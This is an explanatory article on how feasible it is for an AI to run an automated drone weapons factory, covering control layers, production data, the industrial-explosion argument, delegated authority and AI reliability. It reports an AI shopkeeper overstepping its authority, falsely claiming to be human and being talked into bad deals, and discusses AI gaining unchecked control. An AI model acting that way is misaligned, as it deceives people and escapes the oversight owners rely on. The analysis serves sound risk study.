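# AI Control of Automated Weapons Factories: Feasibility, Human Oversight and Security

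## The question and its parts

AI control of automated weapons factories means that an artificial intelligence system, instead of human managers, would direct a plant that makes weapons with almost no workers. A *robot factory* is a plant where machines do nearly all the making, moving and inspecting; it is "lights-out" if it can run with nobody inside. A *controlling AI* decides what the factory makes, when, from what and for whom. The worry is that such a system might gain *unchecked control*, meaning authority that no person or institution can in practice inspect, limit or withdraw in time.

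Governments have argued for more than a decade about "killer robots", weapons that pick their own targets, as the Turkish news channel Anews reported in November 2026. A weapons factory does not attack anyone, but whoever runs it decides how many weapons are made, what software they carry and who receives them. An owner could in principle hand all of these decisions to a machine without building a killer robot. How far that is possible depends first on how the factory works.

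### The layers of factory control

An automated plant runs on control loops. The US standards agency NIST describes their parts in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures something, such as the temperature of an oven that hardens glue. A controller compares the reading with a target value, the set point, and sends a command to an actuator such as a switch, valve or motor. The actuator changes the temperature, the sensor measures it again, and the cycle repeats every few milliseconds or minutes, depending on the process. On an assembly line the controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that stores a program of steps, timings and counts. In smaller plants a PLC can run the line with very little human involvement and no central server.

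Engineers sometimes nest these loops, so that the output of one becomes the set point of another. Whoever chooses the set points for the top loop therefore steers all the loops below it without having to command the motors directly.

Larger plants arrange the loops in levels. Engineers usually describe these levels with ISA-95, a family of standards that the International Society of Automation has maintained since the mid-1990s. The OPC Foundation's summary, *ISA-95*, adds the pace at which each level works. The last column applies the levels to a line that builds drones.

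| Level | What happens there | Pace | On a drone line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Business planning and logistics | Months to days | Accept an order, buy motors |
| 3 | Production management: scheduling, quality, stock | Days to seconds | Choose which batch to build tonight |
| 2 | Machine control, mostly by PLCs | Under a second | Run a robot arm through its sequence |
| 1 | Sensors and actuators | Continuous | Measure and turn a screw |
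| 0 | The physical process | | The frame, the glue, the motor |

A safety instrumented system works alongside this stack. It has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and it brings a process to a safe state when a reading crosses a preset threshold. NIST associates these systems mainly with chemical works, refineries and nuclear plants, but one would clearly suit a hall where machines handle explosives. Engineers traditionally kept them physically and logically apart from ordinary control, so that a fault in one could not disable the other. Some newer designs let the two communicate, or combine them in one device. Keeping the safety system off the plant's network, as in the older designs, also puts it out of reach of an AI system that runs the plant over that network.

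An AI system could sit at any level, and its reach would depend heavily on which one. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, maps where AI is typically used, though it numbers the levels slightly differently, with PLCs at Level 1. Predictive models usually work at the lower levels, where they flag odd sensor readings or forecast when a machine will need repair. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, usually work in the business layers, sometimes on data exported from the plant. The agencies wrote that LLMs "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, and they advised owners to limit any active control by AI without a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves the particular action. The advice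 is for owners of critical infrastructure, a category in which NIST includes the defence industry.

Companies have already moved AI into several of these positions. Siemens reported in October 2026 that an AI agent at its electronics factory in Erlangen drafts production scenarios when new orders arrive and shows human planners the effects of each. The company tests the proposals on a digital twin, a software model of the whole plant, before anyone acts on them. This agent does planning work, and the factory still employs about 1,000 people. A second Siemens agent, announced in November 2026, works at the engineering stage, where it checks existing control logic for process plants and builds new control modules. An ordinary controller then carries out the procedure the AI has written. Customers can also now connect AI models directly to Siemens PLCs, for instance to control motion, according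 to *Siemens Expands Automation Portfolio Toward AI-Powered, Autonomous Production* in Automation World.

Smaller research projects have gone further. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) put LLM agents in control of a simulated six-module factory. It compared three arrangements: a central orchestrator, a group of equals, and a single agent that did everything. In all three, the agents diagnosed faults for which nobody had programmed a response. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) refitted the controls of a modular production facility so that LLM agents at different levels could plan the work and operate the equipment. A "controlling AI" can therefore be a single program or several agents that divide the levels between them.

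The nearest commercial counterpart to a single controlling system is the "AI Brain", which Siemens and NVIDIA described as an aim in a joint press release. It would test improvements on a factory's digital twin and turn the successful ones into changes on the shop floor. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 publications on industrial agents built around LLMs and similar models. Three quarters of the systems were prototypes or in early validation, and only 9.1 per cent of the publications offered evidence oriented towards deployment. Most of the agents assisted users, monitored equipment or tuned processes; fewer did planning and scheduling, which a controlling AI would have to do. Industry has probably progressed further than academic papers show, because they lag behind practice, but less than press releases suggest.

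### Automation, autonomy and the autonomous weapon

*Automation* is a machine carrying out a fixed procedure without a person doing the work. *Autonomy* is a system choosing its own actions towards a goal, within limits that people have set. Henkel and colleagues distinguish autonomy from a high degree of automation, citing the researcher David Kaber, who ties autonomy to three separate conditions: viability, independence and self-governance (roughly, that a system can keep itself going, do without help and direct its own conduct). A bottling line that has repeated one program for thirty years may need no workers and still have no autonomy. Siemens now advertises what Automation World calls goal-based automation, in which the manufacturer states the aim and the AI works out the steps. Despite its name, this is autonomy by the definitions above, even if people do half the assembly by hand.

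An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The U.S. Department of Defense directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) uses nearly the same definition and counts a weapon as autonomous even when an operator can watch and override it. Others use the term more loosely. A contributor to the law and policy journal Just Security complained that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that people routinely confuse it with related terms such as "semi-autonomous". Four cases show how these terms differ.

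Naval mines are hard to classify. Once a crew lays a mine, a sensor and a trigger determine which ship it destroys, with no further human action. Read literally, the definition covers mines, although their mechanism follows a fixed rule and does not choose in the sense that autonomy requires. (Anews notes more generally that not all autonomous weapons rely on AI.) The Department of Defense avoids the problem by explicitly excluding mines from the directive.

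A remotely flown drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a pilot finds the target and decides to strike it. The drone may still use some automation, such as software that holds it level.

The department classifies a self-guiding drone by who selects the target. If an operator marks one particular vehicle and the drone then homes in on it unaided, the department calls the weapon semi-autonomous, because the operator chose the target. If the operator instead sends the drone to search an area for any tank of a certain model, the weapon is autonomous, because the department does not accept a type of tank as a "specific target group" and the drone itself is therefore selecting the target. The same airframe can fall into either category, possibly with the same software.

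A drone plant with no staff is not a weapon, however autonomous it is, because it does not select targets. Its products need not be autonomous either, since it might build only drones that people fly, while a workshop staffed by human assemblers might build autonomous weapons. The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so it presumably does not cover a factory even when it covers the factory's products.

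### An invented plant

A hypothetical plant directed by one AI makes 10,000 small attack drones a month. If it runs day and night, it finishes a drone about every four minutes. If each drone has four rotors, the plant uses 40,000 motors a month.

Although the plant is invented, the number is plausible. General James Mingus, the US Army's vice chief of staff, expected in October 2025 that the service would be making 10,000 small drones a month within a year, according to DefenseScoop. The Army planned to spread production across a network of sites, as Defense-Aerospace described in *Army Pushes 3D-Printed Drone Production Through SkyFoundry Network* (2025), whereas the invented plant does it all at one site. An arsenal could already print airframes, but brushless motors and other parts were harder, especially because the Army wanted a supply chain free of foreign-made components.

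Four things connect it to the world:

- Suppliers deliver motors, batteries, wiring and circuit boards against orders that the controlling AI places.
- An explosives store holds the charges, apart from the assembly hall.
- A software update server loads each drone's software and can send it new versions after delivery.
- A military customer orders the drones and receives them.

Producing and using an armed drone involves seven decisions. Someone has to *order* the drones, specifying the number, model and recipient. A person or a system then decides when to *build* them and whether to *load explosives*, which turns a small aircraft into a munition. The next decision is to *release* a consignment from the factory to a named customer. Once the drones are in the field, somebody must *arm* each one, choose its *target* and launch the *attack*.

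The first four decisions belong to the plant, mostly at Levels 3 and 4, where work takes hours or days and a person would have time to check it. The definition of an autonomous weapon covers only what happens after activation, at the end of the chain. Fielding, the Department of Defense's term for the point at which a weapon becomes available for operational use, falls between the two. An owner could also delegate the seven decisions separately, for example by letting the AI schedule production but requiring a person to sign off on every release, or the reverse. A system's *delegated authority* is the set of decisions it may carry out without a person's approval, and in this plant it could include one decision or nearly all of them.

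The update server makes it harder to separate the plant from the battlefield. A drone that left the plant in March can receive new software in June, and that software may govern how it recognises a target. A controlling AI with access to the server would therefore have some influence over the last three decisions, even if every soldier in the field followed the rules.

### The worry as five premises

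People who fear an AI in command of a weapons factory are usually making several claims at once. Laid out in order, they are:

1. Machines can make weapons with almost no human labour.
2. An AI system could run that production.
3. Someone would grant it the authority to do so.
4. The checks on that authority would fail, or someone would remove them.
5. Nobody could then stop the result in time.

Each of these premises can be true or false regardless of the others. The first could hold without the second if a plant ran without workers on fixed programs while human planners made every choice. An AI could also schedule the shifts of a few thousand human assemblers, who could walk out, in which case the second would hold without the first. A ministry might refuse authority to a capable system or grant it to an incapable one. The fourth premise does not imply the fifth, since inspectors may miss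 something for weeks while a supplier may still halt the line by no longer sending motors.

The fifth premise needs to quantify "in time." At its normal rate, the invented plant would make about 110 drones in eight unsupervised hours and about 2,300 in an unsupervised week. Whether either number would be catastrophic depends on how many of the drones carry explosives and have left the plant.

The full worry needs all five premises to be true, so its probability is the chance of the first, multiplied by the chance of the second given the first, and so on. If each step had an 80 per cent chance, a figure chosen only for illustration, the probability of the whole would be about 33 per cent. The conditional chances need careful estimates because one event can make several premises more likely at once. For example, a government short of drones during a war has a motive both to hand over authority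 and to drop the approvals that slow production.

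## Weapons production without people

The first premise is that machines can make weapons with almost no human labour. It has to hold at every step of production, because a single manual job would keep people in the factory. Small attack drones are a fair test of the premise because they are among the simplest guided weapons that armies buy in bulk. Many of their parts also resemble those of phones, toys and power tools, which manufacturers have spent decades learning to make by machine.

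### From parts to a finished drone

The airframe is the easiest part to make without people. *Army's big drone ambition runs into the hard part* (Judson, 2025) reports that the US Army prints its drone frames at Rock Island Arsenal in Illinois. A 3D printer can build a frame layer by layer with nobody watching. Someone usually has to remove the finished part, clean it and start the next job, though a robot arm could do this too. Size is not much of an obstacle either. TechRadar's *A giant 3D printer is turning digital designs into military boats faster* describes Haddy, a Florida company that went from printing furniture to printing drone boats with robot arms.

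The Army has had more trouble with motors. Small drones use brushless motors, in which electronics switch the current through copper coils to turn a ring of magnets. Machines can wind the coils, but in October 2025 Lieutenant General Christopher Mohan told Judson that the Army would have to buy them. Tobyhanna Army Depot in Pennsylvania has since taken on the work. It aims to make more than 500,000 motors, according to Defense Daily's *Interview with Col. Ben Kilgore, commander of Tobyhanna Army Depot*, but ExecutiveGov's *Tobyhanna Army Depot Launches Campaign Plan for DOW Goals* still placed both low-rate and full-rate production in "the coming year". Jamison (2026) reported in *Army Taps SGT for $80M UAS Parts Facility Modernization Deal* that the Army also awarded a Siemens subsidiary $80 million to turn Anniston Army Depot into a hub for drone components. Siemens will test the production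 processes there on digital twins before putting them into use. The invented plant needs 480,000 motors a year, which is almost all of Tobyhanna's target if that target is yearly.

Circuit boards need the least human work of any part. One machine places the components, an oven melts the solder and cameras inspect the joints, while people load reels of components and repair the boards that fail. Tobyhanna plans to make between 500,000 and a million boards by the 2027 fiscal year, using chips made elsewhere.

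Drone plants usually buy batteries and cameras as finished goods, so they have little to automate beyond joining cells into packs and plugging in parts. Chinese companies dominate the supply of batteries, brushless motors and propellers, according to AviationPros' *US Starts at 'Basically Zero' in Building Cheap Military Drones*. Teal Drones, a manufacturer in Utah, pays extra for parts that comply with US rules. A factory that buys its parts can look almost unmanned while its suppliers employ thousands of people, so counting only the factory's workers understates the labour in each weapon.

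Most of the people work in final assembly. AviationPros describes workstations crammed with tools and parts at Vector Defense, another Utah company. Under the Army's plan, as described in Swank's *RIA-JMTC leads the charge in 3D-printed drone production* (2025), machines at Rock Island would print the frames and skilled workers at Tobyhanna would install the electronics and sensors. Wiring is particularly hard for robots because a cable bends differently each time an arm picks it up, and the connector has to go into a small socket at the right angle. Carmakers have the same difficulty. According to Vezess' *Elveszik az autógyártók munkáját* (2026), a Hungarian account of research by Gartner and Warburg Research, they have automated every step except fitting wiring harnesses and interior parts. That probably overstates automation at the average car plant, but it suggests that these two tasks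 are among the hardest to automate. The same research forecasts the first "dark" car factory by 2030, but says manufacturers would have to redesign the vehicle first. Drone makers could redesign their products more easily, for instance by putting most of the electronics on one board and replacing loose wires with connectors that snap together.

Testing is already partly automatic. A rig can spin each motor, record the camera's picture and reject any unit with readings outside set limits. Finding out why a unit failed takes more judgment, and people will probably keep that job longer than most.

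The explosive charge is the production step with the least public evidence. Owners have a strong reason to keep people away from such dangerous work, and munitions plants have long run their riskiest operations by remote control. A drone factory can also skip the step. *Anduril, one year later*, in the Dayton Daily News, reported that Anduril, the company behind the best-known American drone plant, plans to use no explosives at its Ohio site, so any warheads must be added elsewhere. The invented plant has its own explosives store, which makes it more self-contained than Anduril's.

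Packing can already be automated for most consumer goods. A consignment of weapons also needs someone with the authority to sign for it, but signing takes very little labour.

### Factories that run in the dark

Manufacturers of phones, shavers and robots have come closest to running factories without people. *A oscuras y sin empleados*, an article in the Argentine newspaper La Gaceta, gives second-hand accounts of three such factories. Xiaomi's factory in Changping, Beijing, which opened in 2024, can make 10 million smartphones a year with nobody on the assembly line. Technicians and software developers supervise it from a control room outside the production area. The newspaper's claim that a phone comes off the line about every second cannot be right, since 10 million a year is about one every three seconds.

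At the Philips shaver plant in Drachten, the Netherlands, nine people work alongside 128 robot arms. They inspect random samples, maintain the machines and step in when an arm fails or needs a calibration the system cannot do itself. They also reprogram the line whenever Philips launches a new shaver. FANUC's plant in Yamanashi, Japan, where robots assemble robots, can run for 30 days without people.

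If the hypothetical plant matched FANUC by running for 30 days without anyone going inside, it would make about 10,000 drones in that time. It would need to start with 40,000 motors and all its other supplies in stock, or receive deliveries from lorries that unload themselves.

All three factories make large numbers of a fixed design, but combat drone designs change often. In Ukraine, where each side keeps finding countermeasures to the other's drones, software and components can need updating within weeks, according to AviationPros. A line that needs engineers for every new shaver model would need them almost constantly if the product changed each month. General-purpose equipment reduces the problem, since a 3D printer can switch to a new frame when it receives a new file. AI that writes control programs, like the Siemens engineering agent, might reduce it further. Until then, factory owners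 have a good reason to keep people on the line if they make weapons that change quickly.

### What the weapons plants look like

Anduril has chosen to automate little of its Fury production at Arsenal-1, its plant near Columbus, Ohio, despite putting about $1 billion into the site. It began building the Fury, a jet-powered drone that flies in formation with crewed fighters, there in March 2026. Breaking Defense's *As Fury production starts, Anduril pledging a different production approach at Arsenal-1* describes a line of 22 workstations with hardly any robots, which about 30 workers were to start up. Workers assemble the structure at the first four stations, add fuel, hydraulics and avionics at the next ones, and only run tests at the last three.

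Anduril left out the robots on purpose. John Malone, who runs Fury production, worked at Tesla when it tried to automate the entire Model 3 line. He said this "really threatened the ramp" and that Tesla ended up building cars in a tent in the parking lot. He would rather have people build the first aircraft and find out which jobs machines should take over. Painting, transport and material handling are the likely candidates, according to Axios' *Massive Anduril weapons plant preps for production*.

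Staff numbers have gone up quickly. The plant had some 50 workers in January 2026 and about 140 in late July, when it finished its first Fury, as WVXU's *Anduril Industries shows off first Ohio-built autonomous drone* (2026) reported. In March the company had expected roughly 250 by the end of the year and more than 4,000 within a decade, according to Stone (2026), in *High-speed combat drone production starts at new US Anduril plant in days*. It passed 300 by 19 October, going by the company's own count in J News Network's *Anduril’s Arsenal-1 workforce in Pickaway County passes 300 employees* (2026). So Arsenal-1 is hiring ahead of plan, which is the opposite of what one would expect if it were moving towards an unmanned factory. (Not all of these people build Furies, because Anduril also planned to start making an interceptor, a cruise missile and a classified product there during 2026.)

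Ohio's subsidies also give the company less reason to do without workers. The company promised the state 4,008 jobs, and the subsidies include $310 million in grants and a job-creation tax credit that could be worth more than $450 million.

Anduril is willing to automate some production. In October 2026 it announced a $3.7 billion plant for submarine components, which American Machinist's *Anduril’s Multi-Billion-Dollar Brownfield Plan to Boost Sub Program* (2026) describes as highly automated and high-volume. A new aircraft that workers are still learning to build is a poor candidate for robots. Submarine components probably change less from year to year, which gives Anduril more time to recover the cost of the machines.

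Container factories are a much smaller attempt at the same thing. The American firm Machina has developed mobile plants that could make LUCAS, a cheap American attack drone, close to the front, according to Geekweek's *USA będą produkować drony w ciężarówkach jeżdżących po drogach*. A photograph with the article shows a robot arm working on a drone's metal structure. A container can hold the equipment for shaping airframes, but presumably not a chip plant or a magnet works as well, so other parts would still have to come by road.

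The Army has retreated from its most ambitious plan, the SkyFoundry programme, which was the source of the 10,000-a-month goal. The programme split the work between depots, with frames at Rock Island, electronics and motors at Tobyhanna, moulded propellers at Red River in Texas and prototypes at Blue Grass in Kentucky. By March 2026 Rich Martin, an Army supply official, was calling it "100 percent a commercial partnership" and conceding that neither the Army nor the country could yet produce drones at the level required, as Defense Daily's *Army’s SkyFoundry Plan To Build Own Cheap Drones Has ‘Evolved’* reported. The Army has since shifted from building whole drones towards making their components, according to Defense Daily's *Army Rapidly Boosting UAS Component Production At Tobyhanna*. The invented plant is therefore bigger than anything the Army now plans to run alone.

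Private companies are also some way short of it. In March 2026 the Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme ordered 30,000 attack drones from 11 manufacturers for delivery over five months, or 6,000 a month in total. By mid-September only three of the companies on its public leaderboard had delivered everything, according to AviationPros. Travis Metz, who runs the programme, said it would have ordered just under 200,000 drones in total by February 2027, while Ukraine would make six to seven million small attack drones in 2026 alone (Reuters, *Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine’s wartime output*, 2026).

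| Producer | Product | Drones a month | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arsenal-1, Ohio | Fury jets | Up to 12, on three shifts | WVXU |
| AeroVironment, Utah | Switchblade attack drones | 400, a target for 2027 | AviationPros |
| Vector Defense, Utah | Small quadcopters | A few hundred, rising to thousands | AviationPros |
| Teal Drones, Utah | Small reconnaissance and first-person-view drones | 3,000 | AviationPros |
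| The invented plant | Small attack drones | 10,000 | |
| Ukraine, all makers | Small first-person-view attack drones | About 500,000 | Reuters |
| Russia, all makers | Small expendable drones | About 600,000 | AviationPros |

The national figures are rough. Russia's comes from Ukrainian intelligence, and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has given a higher one for Ukraine, 10 million drones in 2026, which may cover more types. Even so, a country at war makes far more drones than a single American factory. As far as is publicly known, much of Ukraine's output comes from workshops where people, not robots, solder and screw the drones together.

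The first premise is therefore nearly true for components but not yet for finished weapons. Machines can make almost every component with few people present, and a company that designed its drone for robotic assembly could probably reduce the assembly crew to about nine people, as at the Philips plant. No weapons plant is publicly known to have done this. The obstacles seem to be cost and timing more than physical limits, and a large, steady flow of money could remove some of them.

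### The money for drones

The Trump administration asked for $53.6 billion to expand drone production in the 2027 fiscal year, according to the trade site MeriTalk, though much of the money may never arrive. A Bloomberg Intelligence estimate, cited by AviationPros, puts the request for autonomous warfare at about $55 billion, of which roughly $17 billion would buy uncrewed systems. The $17 billion is enough for 3.4 million drones at the average price of $5,000 the Pentagon paid in its March order, but a good part would go on larger craft such as the Fury jet, which may cost about $20 million.

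The administration put the $53.6 billion in a separate $350 billion package that may not pass. The package would go through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass certain spending by simple majority. The Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee has said that a package of that size is "not going to happen" and suggested about $100 billion instead, according to Defense Daily. Leading Senate Democrats doubted that any defence reconciliation bill would pass before the new Congress sits.

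The regular spending bills offer far less. The Senate committee's version has $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an extra $3 billion for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group. MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill* reported that the House committee's version gives that group $1 billion.

Steady funding may matter as much to automation as the total amount. A robot line costs a great deal before it makes its first drone, and it pays for itself only if orders continue for years. Hand assembly is cheaper to start and to abandon, so a single burst of spending would probably lead to more hand assembly and fewer robots. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues more generally that one-time funding undercuts the stable signals that encourage companies to invest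 in production capacity. The committee also noted that almost a year after Congress passed the previous reconciliation money, the government had committed only half of it.

### Robots that build robots

The factories described so far stay the size that people chose to build. Production could also expand itself, because a factory that makes robots can use some of them to make more robots. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, based an argument on this loop in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025).

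A company that doubles its machines today usually needs more people to run them, and the number of people grows slowly. If AI and robots could do those people's work, industry would produce its own workforce. Part of each year's output would go into the robots and factories that do the next year's work, so growth would compound. Growth would also speed up if research shortened the time robots took to build the next generation of robots.

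Forethought expects this to happen in stages. AI systems would first direct human workers, which Forethought thinks could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, in factories that could copy themselves roughly once a year. Much later, machines built at the scale of molecules might copy themselves even faster.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), describe the industrial explosion as the last of three stages. AI first takes over research, research then produces new technology at great speed, and industry finally expands with robots in place of people. They are most concerned that institutions would have very little time to respond, including to anyone who used automated forces to seize power. Forethought also published this paper, so the two works represent one line of argument rather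 than independent support for each other.

How fast the loop runs depends on two numbers: how many new robots each robot helps to build in a year, and how many wear out. Suppose that every ten robots build six new ones a year and that one of the ten wears out. Each robot then yields half a new robot a year, net of wear, and the stock grows by half every year. The doubling time *t* satisfies 1.5^*t* = 2, which gives

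*t* = ln 2 / ln 1.5 ≈ 1.7 years.

A thousand robots would become about 7,600 after five years and nearly 58,000 after ten. If three in ten robots wore out each year instead of one in ten, the net yield would fall to 0.3 and the doubling time would rise to about 2.6 years.

Robots already assemble robots at FANUC's plant in Yamanashi. But FANUC sells the robots it makes, so the factory's own stock does not have to grow. Assembly is also only the last step in making a robot. For growth to compound without outside help, machines would have to make everything that goes into a robot, and most objections to an industrial explosion are ultimately about an input that machines cannot yet make.

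Chips are the hardest parts to produce. A robot needs processors and motor controllers, and a modern chip plant costs billions of dollars and takes years to build. Many robot motors, like drone motors, use rare-earth magnets, most of which come from China. American drone makers have already found it hard to avoid Chinese suppliers. Adam Bry, the head of the drone company Skydio, said that anyone who claimed "purely zero" dependence on China was "probably deluding themselves", because a supplier several steps back in the supply chain may still buy there. A robot factory would have the same problem with a larger number of parts.

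If suppliers can provide enough magnets for only 500 extra robots in the first year, and raise deliveries by 10 per cent a year after that, the thousand robots become about 9,000 after ten years instead of 58,000. In the long run, the stock can grow no faster than the magnet deliveries, which double about every seven years, however quickly the robots can build one another.

Mines and power stations impose similar delays. A new mine commonly takes more than a decade to open, and a large factory may wait years for a connection to the grid. Defenders of the argument can reply that robots could also dig the mines and build the power stations, and that high prices would draw effort towards whatever was scarcest. This reply is fair for an economy in which robots can do nearly any job, but it is much weaker for a single weapons plant in the next few years, because that plant would have to buy its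 chips and electricity from suppliers that humans still run.

Permits are a more flexible limit. Colonel Eloy Martinez, who commands Rock Island Arsenal, told Judson that the Army had many laws to obey and, unlike Ukraine, no "existential crisis" pushing it to move faster. A government that believed it faced such a crisis could presumably waive many of the rules in weeks, but it could not open a mine that quickly.

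Repair brings the human worker back. The Philips staff still deal with the faults that the robots cannot, and a workforce that multiplied would produce more faults every year. Suppose that a hand-run drone plant makes 10,000 drones a month, and that robots then take over nineteen-twentieths of the labour, leaving people with repairs and a few awkward jobs. Each drone now needs only one-twentieth of the human work it did before, so the same staff can support twenty times as many drones. If the plant cannot hire, output can rise at most twentyfold, however many robots it adds:

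maximum growth = 1 / (share of the labour that people must still do) = 1 / 0.05 = 20.

Both assumptions could fail. A government at war could move people into repair work, which would raise the ceiling. Better robots could halve the human share to one-fortieth, which would double the ceiling to fortyfold. The ceiling disappears only when the human share reaches zero, so Forethought's argument depends on robots that can replace all human labour, not just most of it.

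A twentyfold rise in output would still matter a great deal to an army, so automated weapons production is worrying even without a full industrial explosion. If output grew by half each year, in step with the robots, the plant would reach the limit set by its need for people after about seven and a half years. It would then be making 200,000 drones a month, less than half of what Ukraine makes now.

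## Giving an AI authority over a factory

Even a plant without workers needs someone or something to decide what it makes. The second premise is that an AI system could do this job. Companies call a machine "autonomous" whether it chooses the customers or only sets the speed of a conveyor belt, so a better measure of a factory's autonomy is how much authority the owner has delegated.

### Seven steps of delegated authority

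The owner of the invented drone plant could hand it over in seven steps, each of which adds one kind of decision.

| Step | What the AI may do without approval | What a mistake could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Nothing; it proposes and a manager decides | A manager's time, or a bad idea that the manager accepts |
| Schedule | Choose which batch to build and when | An idle shift |
| Operate machines | Start, stop and adjust equipment | Scrapped frames, a broken robot, a fire |
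| Buy materials | Commit money to suppliers | A month's supply of unusable motors |
| Change designs | Alter parts, software or test limits | The same fault in about 330 drones a day |
| Choose customers | Accept orders and release drones | Weapons in the wrong hands |
| Set production goals | Decide how many weapons to make, and what for | An arsenal that nobody ordered |

Mistakes get harder to undo further down the table, but the work does not necessarily get harder. Scheduling production of 10,000 drones across shared machines is a difficult mathematical problem, while choosing a customer may only require changing one line in a database. An owner can also skip or cap steps, for instance by letting the AI buy screws only up to a fixed sum.

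Only the last step, in which the system sets its own production goals, goes beyond autonomy as defined earlier, because the owner no longer decides what the plant is for.

### An AI shopkeeper

The closest public trials of an AI running a whole business involve small shops. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a trial of about a month in which the company's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran an automated store in its San Francisco office, with authority to set prices. Anthropic ran the trial with Andon Labs, a firm that evaluates AI safety. The shopkeeper, nicknamed Claudius, was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it set prices poorly and lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius".

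The second phase partly reversed this position, leaving Claudius with most of the ability it needed to buy stock but no authority to do so. Anthropic switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and gave Claudius a customer database, a web browser and a record of what it had paid for each item. It also made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them, which was among the most useful changes. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business opened branches in New York and London. Claudius could now find a supplier, compare prices and decide what to buy, but Anthropic gave it no means of payment, so it had to go to a person before every purchase.

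Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash, which had to approve its financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent. However, Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic noted that the two agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. A factory owner who used a copy of the controlling AI to supervise it would probably get a similar result.

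Several of the shop's failures would be serious in a weapons plant. An employee convinced Claudius, without any evidence, that a whole department had voted on a name for the chief executive, and Claudius then announced that a human colleague now held the post. It offered another employee work as a security guard, which it had no authority to do, at $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage. Both agents were ready to sign a contract for onions that a 1958 US law forbids. People stepped in each time. At a drone plant, an AI might similarly accept a stranger as the army's new purchasing officer or ship goods in breach of export law.

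Many of Claudius's customers were trying to trick it, and Anthropic had added no special defences. The models are also old now, and a current one might do much better.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* gave AI agents more authority. They advertised goods, haggled and closed deals on behalf of people, who could not intervene once trading had begun. Anthropic ran the market four times, and participants exchanged the goods in one of those runs. People will evidently let an AI buy and sell for them when little is at stake, but this is weak evidence about whether a defence ministry would give an AI authority over a factory.

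### How long a task an AI can finish

Running a plant also involves long jobs, such as working out why a tenth of the motors fail inspection. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI agents, measures how well models handle long tasks. It records how long skilled people take over a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50 per cent *time horizon* is the human time at which the model has a 50 per cent chance of success.

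Time horizons have grown quickly. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that they have doubled every 131 days for models since 2023. The estimate from METR's earlier, smaller set of tasks was 165 days. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, based on METR's data file as accessed in October 2026, gives a horizon of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released three months later.

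A factory owner would hardly accept a system that fails half the time. At 80 per cent success, the horizons of the same two models are about 49 and 70 minutes. From the first model to the second, the 50 per cent horizon more than doubled, while the 80 per cent horizon grew by about two fifths. The models therefore improved at hard tasks faster than they became reliable on easier ones.

The figures are also uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 60.6 hours for Opus 4.6 at 50 per cent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements may come long after a model's release, or never. According to Metavert, the page's last logged update was on 8 May 2026, four months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

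A 12-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a single task, not how long an AI can work before it breaks down. Much of a plant's work consists of short tasks that recur all month, so an AI with a short horizon could keep a stable line running for weeks, yet fail at the first problem that would take an engineer several days.

METR's tasks are mostly software work. Apart from the prototypes described earlier, there is much less evidence about AI models that operate equipment. A large language model often takes seconds to answer, which is too slow for the fastest control loops, so it would choose programs and set points and leave the rest to a PLC. Engineers can program the PLC to reject any set point outside a safe range, which reduces the risk. To handle loose cables, the plant would need a model that guides the robot arm from camera images, and success at office work is weak evidence that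 such a model would be good enough.

### The reliability sum

Small error rates add up over many decisions. If a system gets each decision right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent of one another, its chance of getting *n* decisions right in a row is *p*^*n*. For a system that is right 99.9 per cent of the time,

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37.

An AI that makes an average of one error per 1,000 decisions has about a 37 per cent chance of making 1,000 decisions without an error. If the AI at the invented plant makes only one decision per drone, such as whether the drone passes inspection, it reaches 1,000 decisions in three days. Over a month of 10,000 drones, its chance of making no errors falls to about one in 22,000, and the owner should expect around ten errors. To have a 99 per cent chance of making 1,000 decisions without an error, the AI would need an error rate of about one in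 100,000 or lower.

Current models may succeed at complicated tasks well under 99.9 per cent of the time. METR's curve is logistic, so any two points determine it. The 50 and 80 per cent horizons of Opus 4.6 imply 99 per cent success on tasks that take a person about 20 seconds, and 99.9 per cent on tasks that take less than half a second. These are not reliable estimates, because a small error in the fit becomes enormous at the far end of the curve, but they suggest that a model that is usually right still has to improve a great deal before it is almost never wrong.

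This calculation assumes that errors cannot be corrected, but most factory errors can be. A camera can spot a crooked motor, and a planner can redo a bad schedule the next day. Suppose the plant catches and corrects a share *c* of the errors before they do harm. The chance of harm per decision then falls from 0.001 to 0.001 × (1 − *c*), so better inspection can reduce the risk of harm as much as a better AI can. If the plant catches nine errors in ten, the chance of 1,000 decisions without harm rises from 37 to about 90 per cent. If it catches 99 in 100, the chance is about 99 per cent.

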